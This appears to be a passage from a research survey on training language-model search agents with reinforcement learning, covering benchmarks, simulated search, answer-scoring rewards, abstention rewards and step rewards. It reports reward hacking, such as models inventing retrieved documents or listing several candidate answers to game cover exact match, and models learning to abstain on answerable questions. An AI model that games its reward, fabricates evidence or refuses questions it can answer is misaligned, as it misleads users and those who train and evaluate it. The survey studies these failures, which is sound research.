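| Test set | Search-R1 (base) | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
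| 2WikiMultihopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher has the highest score in every row, but it leads Search-R1 by less than 2 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two datasets that Search-R1 also trained on. Search-R1 has the higher F1 on both. Among the first four datasets, DeepResearcher's larger leads are on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which Search-R1 did not train on. DeepResearcher's training questions may therefore explain these leads just as well as its use of the live web.

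Zheng and colleagues put most weight on Bamboogle because some of its answers lie outside Wikipedia. The conditions on this test were unequal, because only DeepResearcher could search the whole web. Search-R1 searched its local copy of Wikipedia, and R1-Searcher's software restricted every Bing query to English Wikipedia.

In *Beyond Ten Turns*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave all these models the same web search and browsing tools. Search-R1's Bamboogle score rose to 73.6%, four questions out of 125 behind DeepResearcher's 76.8%. Over all seven datasets, Search-R1 averaged 59.0% and DeepResearcher 58.3%, with a different judge model scoring the answers.

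Gao and colleagues also trained two versions of their own system, ASearcher, one with local Wikipedia and the other with the web, which allows a cleaner comparison. Tested on the web, the 7-billion-parameter version trained on Wikipedia averaged 62.9%, and the one trained on the web averaged 61.7%. With 14 billion parameters, the Wikipedia version was again slightly ahead on the judge's scores (65.6% to 64.5%) but behind on F1 (60.0 to 61.5). Training on the live web therefore brings no clear benefit on questions of this kind. However, most of the answers are in Wikipedia, so these tests are weak evidence about tasks that depend on recent or obscure pages.

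### Search results written by a language model

ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a second language model during training, so it needs neither an index nor the live web. When the model being trained writes a query, this second model, the simulator, writes five short documents in reply. Sun and colleagues trained the simulator on real search results, which they collected by having a language model answer questions with a real search engine. A judge model then assessed whether each retrieved document contained enough information to answer its query. Documents that did were labelled useful and the rest noisy. The simulator learned to produce either kind, depending on whether its prompt contains the word "useful" or "noisy".

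The prompt also includes the original question and its correct answer, because the simulator might not be able to supply the fact on its own. A useful document can therefore contain the right answer alongside invented details. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one such document correctly lists Tom Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The noisy documents for the same question are fragments about prize money, time gaps and other years, which are unhelpful but not deliberately misleading.

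Giving the simulator the answer may also make searching too easy. A real search engine has only the query, so a vague query usually returns vague results. The simulator can infer what the model needs even from a poor query, so the model is under less pressure to write good ones.

Training gradually becomes harder. At step i of m, the probability that the simulator produces noisy documents is:

pᵢ = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

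For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the probability starts at 0 and ends at 0.75. It is about 0.10 a quarter of the way through, 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.46 at three quarters, so most of the increase comes in the second half. This is meant to let the model learn how to search and format its answer before it learns to cope with bad results. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, the probability ends at 0.25.

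Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant noise probability of 0.5. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the gradual schedule averaged 34.5% exact match and the constant one 32.6%. But the gradual schedule for this model never goes above 0.25, so it exposes the model to much less noise overall, and the comparison doesn't show that changing the noise gradually matters.

A model trained entirely on invented documents can use a real search engine. Sun and colleagues tested every model with Google. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 8.8% before training, 32.8% after training with a real search engine, and 30.5%, 33.5% and 34.5% after training with simulators of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% after training with simulated search and 39.5% after training with real search. Where simulated search did better, its lead was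 smaller than the gap of almost 3 points that appeared when other researchers retrained Search-R1, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equal.

How much a simulator saves depends on the search provider it replaces. A training run of 200 steps made about 64,000 searches, which would cost $587 through the service that Sun and colleagues used. The processors that run the simulator would cost $18 to $71. Qu and colleagues list another provider at $1 per thousand searches, so the same searches would cost $64 there, slightly less than the $71 for the largest simulator.

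### A model that searches its own memory

In self-search reinforcement learning (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SSRL*), the model being trained writes the search results as well as the queries. It reasons, writes a query, writes what a search engine might return, and continues, all in one uninterrupted passage. Unlike the simulator in ZeroSearch, it isn't given the correct answer in its prompt and has to rely on its memory. The only check on the invented results is the reward for the final answer, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting.

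Training with search results that the model invents can work because a model often has more knowledge than it shows in a single answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given 1,024 attempts at each Bamboogle question and no outside documents, answered 87.2% of the questions correctly at least once. Training makes the model more likely to give the right answer on the first attempt. Fan and colleagues also found that masking the invented results in the update helped, even though the model wrote them itself. Search-R1 masks retrieved passages in the same way.

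After this training, the same Llama model averaged 43.1% exact match on six test sets without a search engine. The ZeroSearch version averaged 41.5% with Google. A closer comparison is reward training on ordinary reasoning, which averaged 38.6%, also without search. Writing imaginary queries and results thus added 4.5 points to the model's score from memory. Training it to do this took less than a fifth as long as ZeroSearch training.

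Fan and colleagues then replaced up to three of the invented results with real ones from Google. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 30.2% to 47.9%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 35.2% to 41.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best at searching its own memory, fell from 43.1% to 35.5%, and its score on Natural Questions dropped from 48.0% to 33.2%. They suggest that real results differ too much from those this model had learned to write. SSRL can therefore teach the form of searching very cheaply, but a model that does well with its own invented passages may not have learned to use real ones.

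### Training over dozens of turns

The questions in these experiments usually need two to four facts. Harder research questions can take dozens of searches, and a limit of four or ten actions prevents a model from trying the longer strategies that would solve them. ASearcher raised the limit to 32 turns for its smaller models and 128 for the version based on QwQ-32B, a model already trained to reason at length.

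To create questions that require long searches, Gao and colleagues had a language model rewrite simple ones by replacing names with descriptions and making exact details vague. It might replace "Michael P. Hein" with a description of him as the first County Executive of Ulster County, New York, or "1934" with "the early 1930s". They discarded questions that QwQ-32B could answer without tools. In the second stage of training, they kept only questions that required at least five tool calls.

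Long rollouts also waste computing time. The longest can contain a hundred times as many tokens as the shortest, and in ordinary batch training the processors sit idle until the slowest rollout finishes. In ASearcher, some processors generate rollouts continuously while others update the model as soon as enough rollouts have finished. A very long rollout can continue through several updates, so successive versions of the model generate different parts of it.

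That saves time, but the model then learns from text that older versions of itself wrote. LiteResearcher provides some evidence that this matters. Qu and colleagues compared making a single update from each batch of rollouts with splitting each batch to make several successive updates. With several updates, the model improved faster at first but then declined. Its accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for AI assistants, was 66.8%, compared with 68.9% with single updates. They didn't test ASearcher's method, but in both cases some of the rollouts come from an older version of the model than the one being updated.

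During training, some of ASearcher's rollouts exceeded 100 turns, and the QwQ-32B version took about 16,000 H800 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning raised that version's GAIA score by 15 points to 58.7%, and its score on xBench-DeepSearch, another set of difficult search questions, by 22.4 points to 51.1%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, with the same web tools, scored 28.6% and 19.5%. The starting model explains much of this gap, since QwQ-32B with only Search-o1's prompting scored 48.1% and 40.3%. Model size also matters, since the 7-billion-parameter ASearcher model never learned to read full web pages usefully, while the 14-billion-parameter model began to do so late in training.

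Later systems also have to fit long rollouts into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. LiteResearcher's 4-billion-parameter model often ran out of context on BrowseComp, a benchmark of very hard-to-find facts. When the text reached 64,000 tokens, the software compressed each earlier tool interaction into one sentence, which raised accuracy from 20.3% to 27.5%. One successful rollout took 35 searches and 47 page visits to identify the author Melissa Marr from six biographical clues. The model ruled out more than 20 candidates before it searched for the rarest clue, a recurring nightmare about a wolf. DeepMiner takes another approach and adjusts its context window during the task, according to the comparison of long-search agents in *FALCA* (2026).

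### Keeping the web still

Longer rollouts make the live web more expensive and less reliable. LiteResearcher made 73.2 million tool calls during training, 45.8 million of them searches and the rest page visits. Qu and colleagues estimate that these calls would have cost $59,000 to $243,000 on the live web. Reading pages can also be slow. In *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), each training iteration took about 2,100 seconds when a 32-billion-parameter model summarized pages on one processor, and 592 seconds when an outside service ran the summarizer.

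Unreliable pages also distort the reward. Two rollouts on the same question may visit the same page, but the page may load for only one of them. If only that rollout finds the answer, GRPO makes the other rollout's queries less likely, as if worse decisions had caused the failure.

The simplest remedy is to save results. *QUEST* (2026) permanently stores searches and page visits, so repeated requests cost nothing and return the same text. *REDSearcher* (2026) sends all requests through a dedicated server with a fallback for failed searches and page visits. Another approach is to train on a frozen copy of the web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) uses the ClueWeb22 snapshot for training and live search for testing.

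LiteResearcher builds its own collection of about 32 million pages from more than a million websites. Qu and colleagues generate questions from Wikipedia and news articles, then search the live web for related pages and add them to the collection. They delete the article that each question came from, so the model has to find the answer elsewhere. Adding pages for each question reduces the risk that evidence is missing, a problem Zhao and colleagues found with the Wikipedia collection. A local search takes about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds online, and opening a page takes 0.17 seconds, compared with 7.9. Qu and colleagues put the cost of these calls at zero, but that figure excludes the servers and the work of collecting the pages.

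LiteResearcher, which was trained on a frozen local copy of the web, scored 71.3% on GAIA when tested on the live web. AgentCPM-Explore, a model of the same size that was trained on the live web, scored 63.9%. Its developers blame unstable web access for much of the noise in its rewards. Reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points to its GAIA score, compared with 15.7 for LiteResearcher. The two systems also used different training questions and methods, so the frozen web may account for only part of the difference. Still, LiteResearcher shows that a model can learn to do long searches on a local copy and then do them on the live web.

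## Rewards for the final answer

The simplest outcome rewards compare the model's answer with the reference answer as strings of text. The choice of comparison affects how the model learns to phrase its answers, and sometimes whether it searches or answers at all.

### Scoring an answer

Before comparing the answer with the reference, exact match converts both to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles. It gives 1 only if they are then identical. Token F1 is calculated from the words they share:

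F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Barack Obama" and the model answers "Barack Hussein Obama". Exact match gives 0. F1 gives 0.8, the harmonic mean of precision (2/3, since two of the answer's three words are in the reference) and recall (1, since both of the reference's words are in the answer).

Cover exact match measures only recall. It gives an answer a score of 1 if the answer contains the reference as an unbroken phrase. The table compares the three scores for the same reference.

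| Answer | Right? | Exact match | F1 | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Hussein Obama | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The 44th President of the United States was Barack Obama | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Barack Obama Sr. (his father) | No | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Barack Obama or Joe Biden | No | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Michelle Obama | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Exact match rejects many right answers but rarely accepts a wrong one. F1 gives partial credit for variations in a name, but it can give a wrong name the same credit. If the reference answer is "Barack Obama", then "Barack Hussein Obama" and "Barack Obama Sr.", his father, get the same score. Each extra word also lowers the F1 score, so training with it favors short answers.

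Cover exact match doesn't penalize extra words, so a model can improve its chances by naming several candidates. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, found that models trained with this reward often wrote long answers that contained the correct answer along with irrelevant information. Matching a phrase inside an answer also fails with negation, since "not true" contains "true". Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, removed all yes/no and true/false questions from their training data for this reason.

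A model judge is a second language model that decides whether the answer is correct, usually by comparing its meaning with the reference. It can accept both of the right answers in the table. Jiang and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference or if a judge approves it. This combined method matched human judgments on 96.4% of answers, compared with 15.8% for exact match. Exact match had such low agreement largely because the models that wrote the answers had never learned to reply in a few words.

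A judge without a reference answer can rely only on its own knowledge, and may reward a wrong answer that sounds right. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer closed-book questions. One 9-billion-parameter judge, working without references, accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. The models memorized the wrong answers that earned a reward, but only for those particular questions. By contrast, training with judges that favoured long answers made the models' answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. Models trained with a judge that had the reference answer did at least as well as those trained with string matching.

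### R1-Searcher's two stages

Song and colleagues first reward the model for searching and only later for answering correctly. In the first stage, which uses 350 questions, the model earns 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer is right. When they omitted this stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered without searching at all.

The second stage uses 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The reward is the F1 score, minus 2 if the format is wrong. A perfect answer in the wrong format earns −1, while a completely wrong answer in the right format earns 0. The penalty is strict because of reward hacking during training. In some rollouts, for example, the model wrote its own "retrieved documents" without making a query.

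The training questions were chosen by how many attempts an untrained 7-billion-parameter model with a search engine needed to answer them. More than half of the second-stage questions took over 20 attempts. Replacing these with easier ones made the trained model search less and lowered its average cover exact match from 60.8% to 58.8%. The variety of questions had a larger effect. Training on both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA gave an average of 60.6%, compared with 54.6% for HotpotQA alone and 43.6% for 2WikiMultihopQA alone.

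The next table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. ReARTeR, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, explores many possible reasoning paths before answering.

| Method and model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.8 | 21.2 | 21.6 | 9.8 |
| ReARTeR, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 36.4 | 48.4 | 25.2 |
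| R1-Searcher, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6 | 62.8 | 54.4 | 28.2 |
| ReARTeR, GPT-4o-mini | 50.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| R1-Searcher, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 31.4 |

With the same Llama model, R1-Searcher beats ReARTeR by 26 to 31 points on the two datasets that supplied its training questions, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other two. Part of the larger gain probably comes from familiarity with the training datasets. The headline 48% improvement on HotpotQA is relative and compares scores of 75.0 and 50.6.

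Song and colleagues also tried different answer rewards in the second stage. Average cover exact match was 60.6% after training with F1, 59.5% with cover exact match and only 39.7% with exact match. Differences in the penalty for wrong answers confound this comparison, because a wrong answer earned −1 under both exact-match rewards and usually 0 or a little more under F1. The model trained with exact match scored close to the F1 model on HotpotQA (62.0% compared with 65.4%) but far lower on 2WikiMultihopQA (29.0% compared with 63.6%).

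Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they retrained Search-R1 with PPO. Training with F1 gave an average exact match of 39.1%, compared with 42.2% when training with exact match. It also gave a lower F1 score (47.1 against 49.6). In the F1 runs, the model increasingly gave no answer, although the answers it did give were right about as often as before. They attribute this to the reward treating a missing answer like a wrong one. Exact match does the same, so this can't be the whole explanation.

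Subtracting 0.1 when the model gave no answer and another 0.1 when it did not search fixed the problem. Training with F1 as the reward then reached 42.9% exact match and an F1 score of 52.5. R1-Searcher's format penalty also covers missing answers, which may be why F1 worked well there.

### Rewarding the format

Search-R1's original reward ignores formatting, although a model that writes its query in the wrong tags gets no search results. In their later empirical study, Jin and colleagues added a format reward with weight λ:

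| | Correct format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Wrong answer | λ | 0 |

The value of λ was 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.2 for the others. The results below are exact-match percentages averaged over the seven Search-R1 test sets.

| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
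| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 31.9 |
| 7B base | 43.1 | 43.4 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| 14B base | 47.9 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 49.1 |
| 14B instruct | 43.3 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 47.1 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the format reward consistently helps, but the score fell in four of the twelve comparisons. It most clearly helped the smallest base model, which had learned little about multi-step search. With PPO, that model's score rose from 4.9% to 15.0% on MuSiQue and from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle. The large gain for the 7B base model with GRPO is harder to interpret, because the run without the format reward had collapsed.

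A larger λ made training converge faster, but too large a value lowered the final score. If λ exceeds 0.5, a well-formatted wrong answer gets a higher reward than a badly formatted right one. Once every rollout is well formatted, the format reward has no effect under GRPO, because right answers then get 1 and wrong ones λ, which GRPO normalizes to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

### Training only the searcher

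In all these systems, one model both searches and answers, so a higher score may come from better searches or better answers. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the common assumption that rewarding final answers also teaches a model to search effectively.

Jiang and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their system, s3, trains a 7-billion-parameter searcher and leaves the answering to a second model whose weights never change. The searcher starts with the top passages for the original question. In each round it writes a query, receives up to eight passages, selects at most three and decides whether to stop. After at most three rounds, the answering model receives the question and the selected passages. The searcher's reward is the improvement over ordinary retrieval:

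reward = accuracy with the searcher's passages − accuracy with the top passages for the original question

For a single question, each accuracy is 1 or 0. If ordinary retrieval already produces a right answer, the searcher can gain nothing and loses 1 if its searches lead to a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues discard such questions, which reduces the training set from 169,615 to 70,286. The second term is then always zero, so in practice the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the selection of questions that matters, since it removes most of those that the answering model could get right without better searches.

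The table shows the percentage of questions Claude 3 Haiku answered correctly when given each searcher's passages. None of the searchers had trained with this Anthropic model. The percentages use the combined score for the general datasets and the model judge alone for the medical ones.

| Source of passages | Six general datasets | Five medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| One retrieval | 51.1 | 74.6 |
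| Search-R1 (7B) | 57.8 | 71.8 |
| s3 | 58.9 | 76.6 |

s3 trained on about 2,400 questions, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, and took 114 minutes instead of 3,780 on the same hardware. Its small lead on the general datasets seems to come from seeing more passages. When s3 received three passages per search, as Search-R1 does, it scored 57.9. On MuSiQue, Search-R1's passages gave better answers (29.3% against 26.2%). On the medical questions, however, Search-R1's passages were less useful than those from a single retrieval.

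The experiment also suggests that training the answers mostly taught Search-R1 to phrase them like the references. By the combined score, 52.7% of Search-R1's own answers were right, compared with 54.0% when an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered from the same passages. But by exact match, Search-R1 scored 43.6% and the untrained model only 17.3%. Exact match can therefore greatly exaggerate Search-R1's advantage over an untrained model.

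Exact match was a poor reward for s3 for the same reason. The answering model usually writes sentences, so most attempts score 0 even when the searches are good. Trained with this reward, s3 averaged 50.5% on the general datasets, slightly below the average for a single retrieval.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the model ReSearch with the model it was trained from. Both were instructed to say "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. On 80 questions, training raised accuracy from 41% to 51% but reduced the share of "I don't know" responses from 19% to 4%.

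The obvious remedy is to rank abstention between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose these three outcomes earn +1, 0 and −1, and the model's answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when p is above 50%. In general, answering pays when:

p > (abstention reward − wrong-answer reward) / (right-answer reward − wrong-answer reward)

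Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer give the same threshold of 50%. To make the model answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, a designer could give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −3 for a wrong answer.

GRPO compares the reward for abstaining with the group's average reward, without calculating this probability. If a right answer gets +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, the average is below zero when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and training then makes abstention more likely. In effect, p is the share of the model's attempted answers that are right.

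In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested these rewards on models that receive documents with the question and do not search. Their binary reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows averages over four datasets.

| Model and reward | Right (%) | False (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
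| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

Llama trained with the three-level reward gives 29 fewer false answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, but also 8 fewer correct ones. Qwen gives about 36 fewer false answers and 10 fewer correct ones, which leaves its accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does.

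Changing the reward for abstention moves the threshold, and the Llama model's behaviour on CRAG, the dataset used for training, changed in the expected direction:

| Abstention reward | Answering pays above | Right (%) | False (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0, but that reward maximizes their main measure, which is right answers minus false ones.

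These rewards also depend on a reliable way to check answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model judge with string matching, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of questions and got none right. String matching probably rejected so many right answers that abstaining earned more reward than answering.

### Abstention in search agents

Abstaining is much easier to learn than searching, and a search agent has to learn to search before it can tell which questions it can't answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and only 0.05 for abstaining. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is right more than 5% of the time. The model reached 49.3% accuracy when trained without the abstention reward, but abstained on 99.9%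 of questions when trained with it.

GRPO's normalization helps explain why such a small reward can have this effect. In a group with one abstention and four wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +2 however small its reward is, the same as a single right answer would get among four wrong ones. Most groups contain no right answer early in training, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to search.

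Zhang and colleagues avoided the collapse by first training the model to imitate 5,000 rollouts from a stronger one. They also adjusted the reward to the difficulty of each question:

abstention reward = 1 − p^γ

Here p is how often a model trained without an abstention reward answers that question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. With γ set to 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on the hardest questions and 0.21 on a question with a 30% success rate. A further adjustment lowers these rewards if the model abstains more than expected and raises them if it abstains less. Out of 100 questions, the resulting model got 53 right and 28 wrong. A model trained with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2 got 49 right and 27 wrong, and one trained with no abstention reward got 55 right and 44 wrong.

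Liu and colleagues propose boundary-aware policy optimization (BAPO), which works without this preliminary imitation. It gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" only if none of the eight rollouts on the question receives any credit for correctness. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the other seven rollouts all try to answer, abstaining receives 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷ on average. Ignoring partial credit, answering has the higher average reward once p exceeds about 15%, a much lower threshold than TruthRL's.

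BAPO also withholds the abstention reward early in training, unless "I don't know" responses fall below 5%. It applies the reward more widely once accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, but still withholds it for questions on which the model produces many different answers.

Averaged over four multi-hop datasets, the 7-billion-parameter BAPO model got 50.5% of questions right and about 36% wrong. The same model trained with GRPO for correctness alone got 51.7% right and 48% wrong. With 3 billion parameters, BAPO scored 44.8% and abstained on 16.8% of questions. Removing the restrictions on the reward, so that every "I don't know" earned 0.5, lowered accuracy to 30.6% and raised abstentions to 53.1%.

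Liu and colleagues also checked whether the abstentions were justified. The GRPO model failed, even with five attempts, on 76.7% of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter BAPO model declined. The GRPO model could answer the rest, so nearly a quarter of the abstentions were on questions that could have been answered correctly.

Training a model to abstain may mostly teach it to use uncertainty it already has. In the closed-book experiments by Yue and Vance, right answers earned 1, abstentions 0.5 and wrong answers 0. On new questions, the trained models were about as good at choosing when to answer as the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. The trained models needed only one attempt per question, which takes much less compute.

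A judge's mistakes can also train a model to abstain on a whole category of questions. To stop one judge from accepting too many wrong answers, Yue and Vance made it so strict that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that the Llama model had answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer to 94% of the questions it had refused. Its overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal the problem, because a model trained with equally strict but random rejections lost about as many right answers, spread over all kinds of questions.

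## Rewards for individual searches and passages

Because an outcome reward gives a whole rollout one score, training discourages a good query if the model later answers wrongly and reinforces a useless one if it answers correctly. In an example from *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a model's search found that Samuel L. Jackson plays the hitman Darius Kincaid, but the model then made a reasoning error, so exact match gave the whole rollout 0. *SOAR* (2026) reports that Search-R1 sometimes fails to find a key fact, makes it up, and still gives the right answer, so the reward reinforces the failed searches.

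A process reward scores an intermediate step, such as one query or one set of results. It is one approach to credit assignment, the broader task of deciding which steps deserve credit for an outcome. PPO's critic is also meant to help with this task, but it is trained only on final scores. Process rewards add information about the searches themselves. This information can come from labelled documents, the text of the reference answer, or the probability that a model assigns to that answer.

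### Matching labelled documents

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, trained models on MuSiQue, whose questions break down into simpler sub-questions, each with a known supporting document. After every search, the model receives this reward:

step reward = information gain − redundancy penalty

To calculate the gain, the software compares the retrieved passages with each labelled document. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on shared words, with rare words counting for more. For labelled document i, cᵢ is the best similarity in this search and mᵢ the best in any earlier one:

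information gain = average over labelled documents of max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

The redundancy penalty is the share of passages in this search that the model had already retrieved.

Suppose a question has two labelled documents. The first search reaches similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to them, so its gain is the average, 0.35. The second search reaches 0.5 and 0.7, which improves only on the second document, by 0.6. Averaged over both documents, its gain is 0.3. If one of its three passages had appeared before, the penalty is 0.33 and the step reward is about −0.03, even though this search found the missing document.

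The reward for the final answer is its F1 score plus a bonus for queries that resemble reference keywords. GPT-4o wrote these keywords for each sub-question, so the full method needs two kinds of labels that most question sets lack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared this reward with PPO trained on the F1 score alone. Average exact match over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle rose from 17.9% to 29.4% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, and from 32.2% to 36.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

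In their further tests, the two models differed in which part of the reward mattered. For the smaller model, PPO with only the information gain added averaged 29.8%, about the same as with both the gain and the penalty (30.0%). For the larger model, removing the penalty lowered the average to 31.5%, slightly below the 32.4% with no step rewards. Rewarding new information therefore helped the larger model only when combined with a penalty for repetition.

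### Notes that contain the answer

AutoRefine, the system that Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Search and Refine During Think*, needs no labels beyond the reference answer. After each search, the model writes a short note of the relevant facts before it continues. The reward has three levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer shares at least one word with the reference | F1 score |
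| The answer shares no words, but the notes contain every word of the reference | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 |

This is not strictly a step reward, because the software checks all the notes together and GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. Its effect also depends on the other rollouts in the group. If all five rollouts in a group answer wrongly and only one has the right answer in its notes, that rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as a lone right answer would get. But if one of the others answers correctly, the rollout with good notes gets −0.31 and the remaining failures get −0.56, so training still discourages its searches, though less strongly than theirs.

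Shi and colleagues tested the notes and the reward separately, using 3-billion-parameter models and the seven Search-R1 test sets. The base model's average exact match was 31.2% with neither, 37.6% with notes alone and 40.5% with both. The instruct model scored 33.3%, 36.0% and 39.6%. The notes added more than the reward for the base model (6.4 points compared with 2.9) but less for the instruct model (2.7 compared with 3.6). By the end of training, the notes contained the answer almost as often as the retrieved passages did, in 100 to 200 tokens instead of 600 or more.

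### A rise in the probability of the answer

Information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO) also needs only the reference answer, but it scores each search separately. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, insert the reference answer after each step and calculate how probable the model finds it. The model doesn't have to generate anything for this. If the answer has several tokens, they take the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, which keeps long answers comparable with short ones. The reward is the change:

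step reward = probability of the reference answer after the step − probability before it

Suppose the probability starts at 0.2, rises to 0.5 after the first search and falls to 0.4 after the second. The step rewards are +0.3 and −0.1. The reward for the final answer is its F1 score, or a penalty if the format is wrong.

IGPO then pools all the step and answer rewards in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A step's advantage is its own normalized reward plus those of all later steps, so an early search also gets credit for what follows. To continue the example, suppose the group has only one other rollout, which makes two searches that change nothing and then answers wrongly. The first rollout gets these advantages:

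| Final answer of the first rollout | First search | Second search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (F1 = 0) | +0.80 | −1.34 | −0.27 |
| Right (F1 = 1) | +1.58 | +1.32 | +2.11 |

IGPO's step rewards reduce the credit problem, but a correct answer can still outweigh them. If both rollouts answer wrongly, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from the question, while IGPO reinforces the helpful first search and discourages the second search. If the first rollout answers correctly, IGPO reinforces both searches, including the one that made the right answer less probable.

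Wang, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models with Google search and tested each part of the reward. The figures are average F1 over seven datasets.

| Model | Outcome reward only | Step rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 32.3 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 7B | 51.9 | 52.8 | 58.7 |

They attribute the 3B model's larger gain to groups in which every rollout earns the same outcome reward. Weak models produce more of these groups, and step rewards make them usable for training.

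*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a 3-billion-parameter model chose documents to read from a fixed set and was trained with groups of only two rollouts. With an outcome reward alone, F1 reached 43.0% at step 50, but by step 150 every output was malformed. Every rollout then received the same penalty, so training could not recover. With step rewards similar to IGPO's, F1 reached 51.8% at step 200. Groups of two produce identical rewards far more often than the groups of 16 in the IGPO experiments, so this failure is probably less likely in normal training.

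Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, object that an IGPO step combines reasoning, query and results. The probability of the answer could rise because the model wrote down a correct guess before searching. They isolate the effect of the documents by replacing them with random ones:

step reward = ln p(answer given the retrieved documents) − average ln p(answer given random documents)

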